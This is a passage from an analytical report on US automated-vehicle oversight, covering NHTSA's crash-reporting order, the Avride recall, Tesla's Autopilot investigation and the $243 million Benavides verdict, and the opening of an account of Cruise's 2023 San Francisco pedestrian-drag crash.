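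A company must report a crash on a public road if its automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and if the crash was serious enough. The threshold is higher for Level 2 than for an ADS:

| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
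| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within five days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Lesser damage, where the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something | No report | Monthly |
| Lesser damage, where another vehicle struck the automated car | No report | No report |

Each row applies only if nothing in the rows above it happened. An injury that needs no hospital visit does not trigger a report on its own.

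NHTSA treats a prototype as an ADS if the company intends the finished product to be one, so a developer can't report it as Level 2 just because a safety operator sits in the driver's seat. The order also defines a crash broadly. If an automated car brakes hard for no reason and two cars behind it collide, its maker may have to report the crash even though nothing touched the automated car.

The five-day deadline is counted in calendar days from when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's own data, a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, and the company must report an alleged crash even if it hasn't yet verified the allegation. Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the following month, as are updates to a five-day report when the company receives materially new information on certain points, such as the severity of an injury.

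A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can sue to compel an answer. NHTSA estimates that preparing a report takes two hours of staff time, but filing one 30 days late could cost a company about $836,000 at the maximum daily rate.

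NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but a company may ask it to withhold three items from the public: the name or version of the automation, whether the car was within its ODD, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA still sees all three when it grants such a request.

### Thirty seconds before the crash

The order's look-back window is the 30 seconds before a crash. The window is most clearly useful when the automation disengages at the last moment. In the following hypothetical timeline, a car is travelling at 65 mph on a freeway with a Level 2 system controlling its steering and speed, and a truck has stopped in the lane ahead.

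| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds before impact | The driver looks down at a phone |
| 4 seconds before | The truck is in plain view, but the system does not slow the car |
| 1 second before | The system disengages and sounds an alarm |
| 0.3 seconds before | The driver touches the brake |
| Impact | The air bags deploy |
| A few minutes later | The car sends its maker a signal that the air bags deployed |
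| 5 days later | The maker's report is due |

The look-back window makes this crash reportable because the system was on for 29 of the 30 seconds before impact. The maker would have to file the same report if the system had disengaged ten seconds before impact or had never disengaged. Under a rule that counted only automation in use at the moment of impact, this would be a human driver's crash, even though the car covered 95 feet in the second after the system disengaged and the driver had no real chance of avoiding the truck.

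The crash would have gone unreported only if the system had switched off while the truck was still more than half a mile away. Software that could predict the crash from that distance could have stopped the car instead. A last-second disengagement therefore doesn't lower a maker's crash count, so its engineers can choose when to hand over control based on safety. The order also covers attempts to switch the automation on during the window, even if it did not engage.

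A late disengagement usually has an innocent cause. Drivers often end Level 2 steering by braking or grabbing the wheel, and the software may disengage because it can no longer interpret the scene. But late disengagements are common enough to distort a crash count, and federal investigators found them in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. The look-back window does not stop a manufacturer from telling a jury or a journalist that the system was off at impact.

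The 30-second window includes some crashes unrelated to the automation. A driver might switch the system off, drive normally for 25 seconds and then hit a deer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main industry group, urged NHTSA to shorten the window to five seconds, the period in a United Nations regulation used in Europe. NHTSA declined, saying that 30 seconds allows for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are unsure whether the car is driving itself. It also said a change would make new figures hard to compare with old ones, and it invited more research.

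A five-second window would be enough to catch the crash in the timeline. It would miss a crash in which a Level 3 car returned control, eight seconds before the collision, to a driver who had been watching a film. Crashes like that would reveal the most about whether a handover design works, so NHTSA's 30-second window is the better choice, even if it is longer than necessary.

The California DMV requires test cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and companies must keep the data for three years. But the requirement applies to a collision "while the vehicle is operating in autonomous mode". Read literally, it may not cover a crash if autonomous mode was disengaged one second before impact.

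### From crash reports to a recall at Avride

The clearest recent result of the federal order is NHTSA's investigation of Avride, a start-up that runs some of its automated cars on Uber's ride-hailing platform. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) attributes the investigation, opened on May 6, 2026, to crash reports filed under the order. It cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, from a fleet of about 200 cars. Investigators watched video of each crash and saw cars changing lanes into vehicles beside them, failing to slow for stopped traffic, and hitting objects that stuck out into the lane. Every car had an operator in the driver's seat. Reuters' *US Opens Probe Into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas* (2026) highlighted NHTSA's concern about "inappropriate assertiveness".

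The only injury alleged in those 16 crashes was minor. Before 2021, NHTSA's routine reporting rules covered a limited set of deaths and injuries, and only when someone alleged a defect, so most of these crashes probably would not have been reported. Many would also have gone unreported under the narrower reporting duty for Level 2 systems. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to exclude crashes with minor damage, but a run of mostly minor crashes exposed the problem at Avride.

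In August Avride recalled the software on all 223 of its cars. According to its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the cars could veer or merge toward a car in the next lane without yielding, sometimes with too little warning for the operator to react. The stated cause was that the system could carry out inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". It is unclear whether a takeover in response to such a manoeuvre would count as a system failure under California's new rule.

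The dates in the filing complicate any claim that the investigation made the cars safer:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 5 to March 26 | Avride releases three updates that restrict lane changes and other sideways moves |
| April 27 | The last of the three has reached every car |
| May 6 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| June 26 | NHTSA demands more information on 21 incidents |
| July 14 | Avride releases an update that warns the operator of a possible sideways collision |
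| August 13 | Avride's safety board decides that the earlier software warranted a recall report |

Avride finished the main repair nine days before the investigation began, so the investigation cannot have caused it. The duty to report may have contributed, since Avride had been reporting these crashes to NHTSA since December and could expect questions. But the repeated crashes were reason enough to change the software without pressure from a regulator. The operator warning came after the investigation opened, but the filing describes it only as an added precaution, so only the timing suggests that NHTSA influenced it.

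NHTSA's influence on the recall is well documented. Avride reviewed the crashes again to answer the agency's questions, and that review led its safety board to file a public report of a defect the company had already fixed. The review also used Avride's own disengagement and near-miss records, so disengagements can evidently still help engineers find a fault when nobody is using them to rank companies.

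### Missing miles, missed crashes and hidden narratives

In response to the investigation, Avride said its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, an entry in a register of AI incidents. Outsiders can't check this from the federal reports because the order doesn't require companies to give their mileage. A company with 10 crashes in half a million miles crashes four times as often per mile as one with 50 crashes in ten million miles, but it would look safer if readers had only the crash counts.

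Several commenters on the 2026 renewal asked for more data, such as mileage and near-misses. NHTSA answered that the order is an early-warning system and that it does not intend the reports as scorecards. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. That is reasonable for a defect investigator, but it leaves the public with raw counts that people will compare anyway. California's new mileage data should help people compare fleets that operate there, but not Avride's cars in Texas.

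The counts also depend on how much a maker knows about its cars. Robotaxi operators monitor their fleets closely and learn of a crash almost immediately. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that a maker may never learn of a crash if the car cannot transmit the details. A maker with good telemetry can therefore report more crashes than a rival with a worse driving system and poorer telemetry.

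The nonprofit Consumer Reports (2026) gave NHTSA two examples of Ford learning late about crashes involving BlueCruise, its Level 2 system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of another in Philadelphia from NTSB investigators who called a month after that crash. Ford had been collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but the NTSB found that it had not designed those programmes to send crash data and had never intended them to serve the reporting order. Consumer Reports wants any maker technically able to monitor its cars to be required to find and report crashes.

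The order's reliance on notice is its closest equivalent to California's old problem. A maker can't easily change whether a crash happened, but it can influence whether it finds out. It also has a small incentive to build cars that record less, because it only has to report crashes it knows about. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that notice can come from any source and not only from the car. This doesn't help when nobody tells the maker about a crash.

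Early reports can be wrong, too, because companies file them before checking the facts. NHTSA compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints, but it rejected calls for independent verification because that would delay the reports. A company can also leave out something it knows, as Cruise did after a crash in 2023.

The narrative is the most useful of the three items that companies may keep from the public. The other fields can show that a car hit a cyclist at a certain time and place, but often only the narrative explains what the car was trying to do. A company must mark the passages it considers confidential and give its reasons, and those passages stay hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the request. Consumer Reports argued that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever," count as confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law requires it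 to protect business information, but promised to keep reviewing what companies withhold.

Redaction also affects lawsuits. An injured person can use earlier crashes to show that a maker knew of a danger, but American courts generally require those crashes to be substantially similar to the one in dispute. A lawyer who can read the narratives can find similar crashes before filing a claim. If the narratives are redacted, the lawyer has to sue first and ask for the details in discovery, which is expensive enough to deter smaller claims. The operational design domain (ODD) field matters too, because a plaintiff may argue, as in *Benavides*, that the car should not have let the driver use the automation where the crash happened.

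### Lighter duties and an unfinished renewal

NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025, four years after serving the first version on 108 companies. The first version required some crash reports within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). An amendment in August 2021 changed little of substance, and another followed in 2023. Some observers had expected the second Trump administration to repeal the order rather than relax it, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

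Until then, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and they had to send an update ten days later. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Companies also tended to call NHTSA directly about the worst crashes. The agency therefore lost little by extending the deadline from one day to five.

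NHTSA also stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. It dropped tow-aways from the Level 2 list and added the $1,000 threshold for an ADS. It estimated that the industry's yearly paperwork fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

The $1,000 threshold mainly excludes crashes in which another driver bumps a stationary automated car. NHTSA acknowledged that a stationary car can contribute to a crash, for instance by stopping where nobody expects it, but judged that minor bumps rarely led to useful findings. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that a small dent on a car covered in sensors can easily cost more than $1,000 to repair, so the threshold may exclude fewer crashes than it seems to.

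The Alliance's larger objection is to the order's coverage of Level 2, which it wants NHTSA to end. Makers have to review every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies, and Level 2 features are spreading fast. By the Alliance's figures, about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year were available with a system that steers and controls speed while the driver's hands stay on the wheel. The Alliance argued that a reporting requirement this large should go through formal rulemaking, and that NHTSA could rely on owners' complaints and its older reporting rules. The spread of Level 2 adds to the burden on makers, but it is also a good reason to keep collecting the reports. NHTSA kept Level 2 in the order, saying that the reports had informed many investigations.

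The current order runs until April 2028, but it also needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal paperwork. Federal law excuses people from answering an agency's request for information if the request lacks a valid approval number. The previous approval dated from March 2023 and lasted three years. In May 2026 NHTSA asked to reinstate it for three years without changing the order. The agency had considered 14 comments, most of which supported an extension. Companies were still filing reports that month, including one that The Machine Record lists for an Avride crash in Austin.

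NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the Alliance the formal rulemaking it wanted and reopen the debate over the 30-second window. The Alliance wants a national system to replace separate state reports, and NHTSA's stated policy is also to replace a "patchwork" of state rules. If NHTSA instead rescinds the order, California will still require companies testing there to send the state the reports specified in the June 2025 version.

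## Tesla Autopilot: blaming the driver, watching the driver

More than half of the 956 crashes that NHTSA reviewed in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot came from reports filed under the federal order. The investigation led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. Twenty months later, the jury in *Benavides* awarded $243 million against Tesla. The recall and the verdict concerned the same weakness, which was that Autopilot drove well enough for people to stop watching the road and was bad at detecting when they had. Because the recall came well before the verdict, the regulator's influence is easier to separate from the jury's here than in most cases.

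### The Level 2 bargain

Autopilot combines distance-keeping cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The buyer pays for relief from driving but still has a legal duty to watch the road, as with any Level 2 system.

People are bad at supervising automated driving. Uber's operator in Tempe was trained, paid and filmed, but she still looked away from the road. A Tesla owner has no such training and no employer monitoring them, so safety depends heavily on how the car monitors the driver's attention.

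Until 2021 Autopilot made that check only through the steering wheel. A sensor measured torque, the slight twist a resting hand puts on the wheel. If it measured too little for too long, the car displayed a message, then chimed, and finally disabled Autosteer, a lockout known as a strikeout. In a motion filed after the *Benavides* trial, Tesla (2025) dated this lockout to August 2016. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a driver could clear a strikeout by shifting into park and back into drive.

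A torque sensor in the steering wheel can detect a driver's hand but not where the driver is looking. In May 2021 Tesla began using a camera above the mirror to check this, but only in cars that already had one. The Model 3 had included the camera since 2017. George McGee's 2019 Model S did not have one, so a software update could not add the check.

According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere, including on Card Sound Road, the unlit two-lane road where McGee crashed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car limited its cruise control to 45 mph off the highway. So the software could detect that the car was on a road Autosteer wasn't meant for, and it responded by limiting the car's speed rather than disabling Autosteer.

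### What 956 crashes showed

NHTSA began investigating in August 2021 because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting emergency vehicles that had stopped at the scenes of earlier crashes. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis called EA22-002, which it closed in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that investigators studied 446 crashes in detail, using video and car logs. They assessed another 510 mainly from the narratives that Tesla had submitted. They set aside 489 of the total, most of them because the data was too thin, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot wasn't fully on. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

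| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 |
| The driver switched off the steering, apparently without realising it | 111 |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of the crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it would have been visible for more than ten. In 82% of the 135 crashes with records of the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

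Most of these drivers had been passing Tesla's attention test, which checked for hands on the wheel. In June 2022, NHTSA reported that the driver's hands were on the wheel during the final second in 37 of the 43 crashes with detailed logs. Checking for hands more often would have done little for those drivers, who needed a system that could tell whether they were looking at the road.

In the third group of crashes, the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to cancel Autosteer but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes closely, and 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Drivers had to turn the wheel hard enough to show they were there, but not so hard that Autosteer switched off. The rival systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering when the driver took over and then resumed it. NHTSA called Tesla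 "an industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use so freely. It also criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver was not in control.

The investigation did not establish how often Autopilot crashes per mile, or whether the same people would have crashed less without it. Tesla mostly receives data from crashes severe enough to deploy an air bag or similar device, and air bags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. The sample also excludes cases where Autopilot kept an inattentive driver from crashing. Tesla can therefore still argue that Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes. NHTSA found only that the design made a foreseeable kind of misuse more likely and that the resulting crashes were avoidable.

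### Control that ended in the last second

According to the June 2022 summary, in 16 crashes with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before the first impact. Some critics concluded that Tesla had programmed Autopilot to shut off so that the company could say a human was driving.

NHTSA did not allege this, and its data can't show it. The figure is an average from a small group of crashes that investigators selected because of what the cars hit. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of them, and a late disengagement can have other innocent causes. Proof of intent would have to come from the code or internal messages showing that Tesla tied disengagement to an unavoidable crash. Tesla would also have gained little by doing this. The federal order's 30-second look-back window makes these crashes reportable anyway,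 and Tesla counts a crash in its published safety statistics if Autopilot was on within the previous five seconds.

The finding is better evidence that the handover could not work. In the crashes with video, an approaching driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. None of the 11 drivers whose cars recorded enough data took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. A warning in the last second comes too late for someone who has been looking elsewhere. In McGee's car, Autopilot aborted about 1.65 seconds before the collision, without recording a cause. At 62 mph that left 150 feet, and the car would have traveled 91 of them while a driver took one second to react.

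### The recall and the inquiry into the recall

Investigators discussed their findings with Tesla several times in the last quarter of 2023, and on December 12 Tesla filed a recall. According to NHTSA, the company accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was an over-the-air update that made the warnings more prominent. It also included additional checks when a driver switches on Autosteer, uses it off controlled-access highways or approaches traffic controls, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention, according to text quoted by Teslarati, a site that follows the company. Tesla did not block Autosteer on roads outside its intended domain.

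By the end of 2025 the update had reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a trip to a garage come close to that rate. But on the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked, citing 20 crashes in updated cars and worrying results from its own early tests. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the update and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

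No recall could have eliminated driver inattention, so twenty crashes in two million cars over four months don't show that the remedy failed. The more serious problem is that drivers have to opt in to the stricter controls, and those most likely to misuse Autopilot are probably the least likely to do so. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

### A driver with 23 strikeouts

McGee's use of Autopilot was the plaintiffs' best evidence that the lockout did not work. The Southern District of Florida noted that he had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, cleared the strikeout and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's system had recorded all this without restricting him further.

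He was also pressing the accelerator, which raised his speed from the 45 mph limit to 62 and overrode the cruise control. About 66 seconds before impact, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. The car kept steering. It detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake.

In their design defect claim, the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that road, that its monitoring should have kept McGee attentive, and that the car should have warned him or braked for what it had detected. In a separate warning claim, they argued that Tesla had not adequately explained Autopilot's limits. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that the warning claim survived partly because a driver might struggle to find the risks in a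 manual that Tesla provided on the car's touchscreen.

The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding evidence. They said the car had sent Tesla a record of the crash within minutes and then deleted its own copy, and that Tesla had for years denied having the data. According to Tesla, Judge Beth Bloom rejected the claim of bad faith before trial and found that the plaintiffs had not been prejudiced. She let the jury hear about the data but ruled it irrelevant to punitive damages. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers still told jurors it showed "consciousness of guilt". Electrek, a trade site openly critical of Tesla, reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025, after the verdict, for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the data. If so, the sanction would weaken Tesla's complaint that the data issue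 was a distraction.

### Why a third of the blame cost $243 million

The jury assigned McGee the remaining 67% of the fault, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The damages broke down as follows:

| | Full damages | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Naibel Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Compensatory total | $129 million | $42.57 million |
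| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | | $242.57 million |

Comparative fault reduced the compensatory damages by two-thirds but did not reduce the punitive damages. If the jury had blamed Tesla for 66% of the crash and kept the same punitive award, Tesla would have owed about $285 million, only 18% more. If the jury had blamed it for 10%, Tesla would still have owed about $213 million. A company that persuades a jury to blame the driver can therefore lose most of the benefit if the same jury awards punitive damages.

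This explains why the main fight over money concerns a cap. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages awarded. The jury's $200 million is within that limit if a court starts from the full $129 million, but not if it starts from Tesla's share. Tesla argued for the smaller base and, under the federal Constitution, for punitive damages no greater than its compensatory share:

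| Possible result | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Award stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $42.57 million |

Either of Tesla's proposed limits would make the fault percentage matter a great deal again. If the limit were three times Tesla's share, each additional percentage point of fault would cost the company up to $5.16 million.

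The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million before trial, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Tesla refused. Only the last of the four results above would make that a good decision. Tesla also wants the underlying compensatory damages cut from $129 million to $69 million, which would lower every total.

Spread over the 2.03 million recalled cars, the whole award comes to about $119 per car, and the compensatory part alone to $21. One such verdict would cost Tesla less than fitting each car with the hypothetical $150 camera from the earlier example, but two would cost more. Such verdicts may be rare, though, because most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the Tesla drivers. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most states a driver found 67% at fault would recover nothing. Tesla's legal exposure for weak monitoring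 therefore comes disproportionately from the people its cars hit.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla blamed McGee alone. He knew the road and its stop sign, and knew that Autopilot would not stop for the sign. He could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him 11 seconds at his speed. His hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, and he was pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that disabling Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car.

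These facts justify giving McGee most of the blame, but they don't rule out blaming Tesla too. He never pressed the accelerator more than 20% of the way down, and Autopilot was designed to stay on at that level. He was relying on it to steer while he searched the floor. The evidence that his hands were on the wheel helps the plaintiffs as much as Tesla, because it shows that he met the monitor's requirement with his head below the dashboard. The NTSB has since investigated a clearer case of override, in which a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

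The second part of Tesla's defence was that the Model S met the industry standards of 2019. This matters because Florida tells juries to judge a design by what was known when the product was made. Tesla said that more than 70 models then offered driver assistance, that only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it to approved roads, and that only four cars used a camera to monitor the driver. It said the Cadillac's system was different because it was hands-free and built around maps, whereas Autopilot followed lane markings and let the driver decide which roads to use it on. Tesla argued that restricting Autopilot would have deprived drivers of a safety feature and the company of data for improving it.

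It is fair to say that cameras were rare in 2019, but the four cars that had them show that they were feasible. The argument about maps is weaker, because Tesla's car already lowered its speed limit according to the type of road. A longer lockout after repeated strikeouts would have needed neither a camera nor a map. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought the suspension rule in the 2023 recall would "probably" have kept McGee off Autopilot that day.

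Tesla's strongest argument concerned emergency braking. It said that systems in 2019 were designed to react to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, while the Tahoe was side-on, in the dark and beyond the end of the road. Its expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo in similar conditions, and Tesla said that no car of that year could have avoided the crash. The plaintiffs objected that the expert had left the cars' driver assistance off. Tesla explained that the Model S's detection ran in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and had no control over the brakes. Braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms, the same problem that led Uber to delay its test car's braking. Tesla argued that it should get a new trial if even one of the plaintiffs' theories was legally inadequate.

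On the warning claim, Tesla said that it had warned drivers repeatedly and that McGee had neither read nor followed the warnings. It also said that evidence about the data dispute, other Autopilot crashes, and statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had inflamed the jury. Two days before the crash, Musk had said he would be shocked if human intervention did not make driving less safe by the following year. McGee had not heard the statements that the plaintiffs used, and Bloom eventually ruled that they could not support punitive damages. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, notes that she had also called the plaintiffs' use of some statements "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking them out of context.

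Finally, Tesla warned that verdicts like this would deter carmakers from offering new safety features. The warning has some merit, since the plaintiffs would have had little reason to sue Tesla over a dropped phone if the Model S had not had Autopilot. But a carmaker can also reduce its liability by keeping the feature and limiting its use, as General Motors did with the Cadillac.

### Two Ford crashes with a camera and a map

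In March 2026 the NTSB reported on two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which has two of the features that McGee's car lacked. BlueCruise works hands-free only on highways that Ford has approved, and a camera monitors the driver's face. In early 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise still hit stationary cars on freeways at night, killing one person in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia.

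The two crashes give some support to Tesla's argument about causation, since neither a camera nor a restriction on roads guarantees that anyone will brake for a stopped car. A camera can confirm that a driver's face is pointing forward, but not that the driver has noticed the hazard or is sober enough to react. Restricting the system to freeways would not prevent crashes on freeways, where all 16 of the emergency-vehicle and road-maintenance crashes in the Autopilot investigation happened. But we can't tell from two crashes how many others the camera prevented. In terms of the earlier formula, they are a reason to lower the estimate of what a camera achieves, but not to zero.

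### From earlier wins to the appeal

Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver had worked before. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury cleared the company over a Model S that had swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot. That October, in the first American trial over a death allegedly involving Autopilot, a jury in Riverside, California, also found for Tesla. In February 2025 a Florida appeal court barred punitive damages in the case of Jeremy Banner, who died when his Model 3 hit a truck in 2019. The decision overturned a lower court's ruling, according to EVMagz.

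*Banner* is Tesla's best argument against the $200 million in punitive damages. The Florida court held that Tesla had not acted with the extreme recklessness that such damages require, because its car met industry and regulatory standards. Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was materially identical. But in a ruling before the *Benavides* trial, quoted by Fortune (2025), Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit.

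Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

Several outside groups filed briefs for Tesla that July. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which a national association of insurers joined, argues that consumers in 2019 would not have expected the missing features. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) focuses on the $200 million punitive award. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the cap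 to Tesla's net share, according to Electrek. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems had died in committee in March. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no decision has been reported since.

### What changed, and what caused it

The best-documented improvement in driver monitoring is the 2023 recall, which, according to the documents, was due to NHTSA. Tesla filed it after meeting the investigators, more than a year and a half before the verdict. The *Benavides* suit had been pending since April 2021, so fear of a trial may have made Tesla more willing to agree, but there is no statement to that effect in the recall record. The case that the suit led to cabin camera monitoring is weaker still, because Tesla switched it on a month after the family sued, which is very little time to develop such a feature. The NTSB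 had been urging carmakers since 2017 to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged.

Since the recall, Tesla has also loosened its monitoring. In mid-2024, its more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), stopped requiring pressure on the wheel as long as the camera showed that the driver was watching the road. That change is defensible because a driver's gaze is better evidence of attention than a hand on the wheel. Letting drivers text is much harder to defend, and nearly every state bans texting at the wheel. But in December 2025, four months after a jury had punished Tesla over a driver who dropped his phone, Musk said that the latest version would allow it, depending on the surrounding traffic. Any pressure the verdict put on Tesla to watch drivers more strictly was not enough to prevent this.

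Tesla gave up the name Autopilot, but a regulator was again the more direct cause. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* reports that a California judge found the name misleading in December 2025, and that Tesla dropped it in February 2026 to avoid a 30-day suspension of sales in the state. California's DMV had started that case in 2022. Tesla also stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. It had a commercial reason to do so, because customers who want automatic steering now have to pay for Full Self-Driving. Car buyers have also brought a class action over the "self-driving" claims, and Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* shows that Tesla is still fighting it. The *Benavides* verdict may have added to the pressure, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

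There is no public evidence that Tesla changed how it stores crash data or how readily it hands the data over. The incentive is mixed, because a company that keeps good records can use them to prove that the driver was pressing the accelerator, but it also preserves evidence that can be used against it, such as a list of 23 strikeouts.

The verdict probably had its clearest effect on settlements. Tesla had refused to settle *Benavides* for $60 million, but by February 2026 it had settled at least four more Autopilot suits, according to Electrek. It had also settled one before the verdict, in April 2024, with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer killed in a Model X, on the eve of trial. Settlements compensate victims and make weak monitoring more expensive for Tesla. They also keep internal documents out of open court, where regulators, rival engineers and future plaintiffs could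 learn from them.

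## Cruise in 2023: what a driverless car does after a collision

General Motors' Cruise also settled with a person its car had injured, but details of the engineering became public. After a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, Cruise commissioned a legal report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical report from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. It filed both with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides (Cruise, 2024). Cruise supplied the evidence and blacked out much of the technical report, so the reports probably present the company as favorably as the facts allow. Even so, they report that the car made a bad crash much worse by pulling over afterward.

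### Two impacts and a drag

At 9:29 p.m. a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at Market and 5th Streets. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She had walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. It carried her on its hood and roof and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, and its driver fled.

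The pedestrian landed about 21 feet ahead of the Cruise car, which was moving at 18.4 mph. The car hit her 0.78 seconds later at 18.6 mph, because it had started braking only a quarter of a second before impact. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again with her underneath, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

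The car stopped dragging her because her body resisted its motion, which made one rear wheel turn by a different amount from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car. Otherwise, the dragging might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, reconstructed the crash from the two reports.

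Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the Cruise car might have done so even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. To miss her, the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which gave it about two seconds to react after the Nissan struck her. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with its own path. Koopman adds that the car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

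A jury could have found for or against Cruise on the first impact. Cruise would have had far more trouble defending the dragging, since Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

### The right manoeuvre for a different crash

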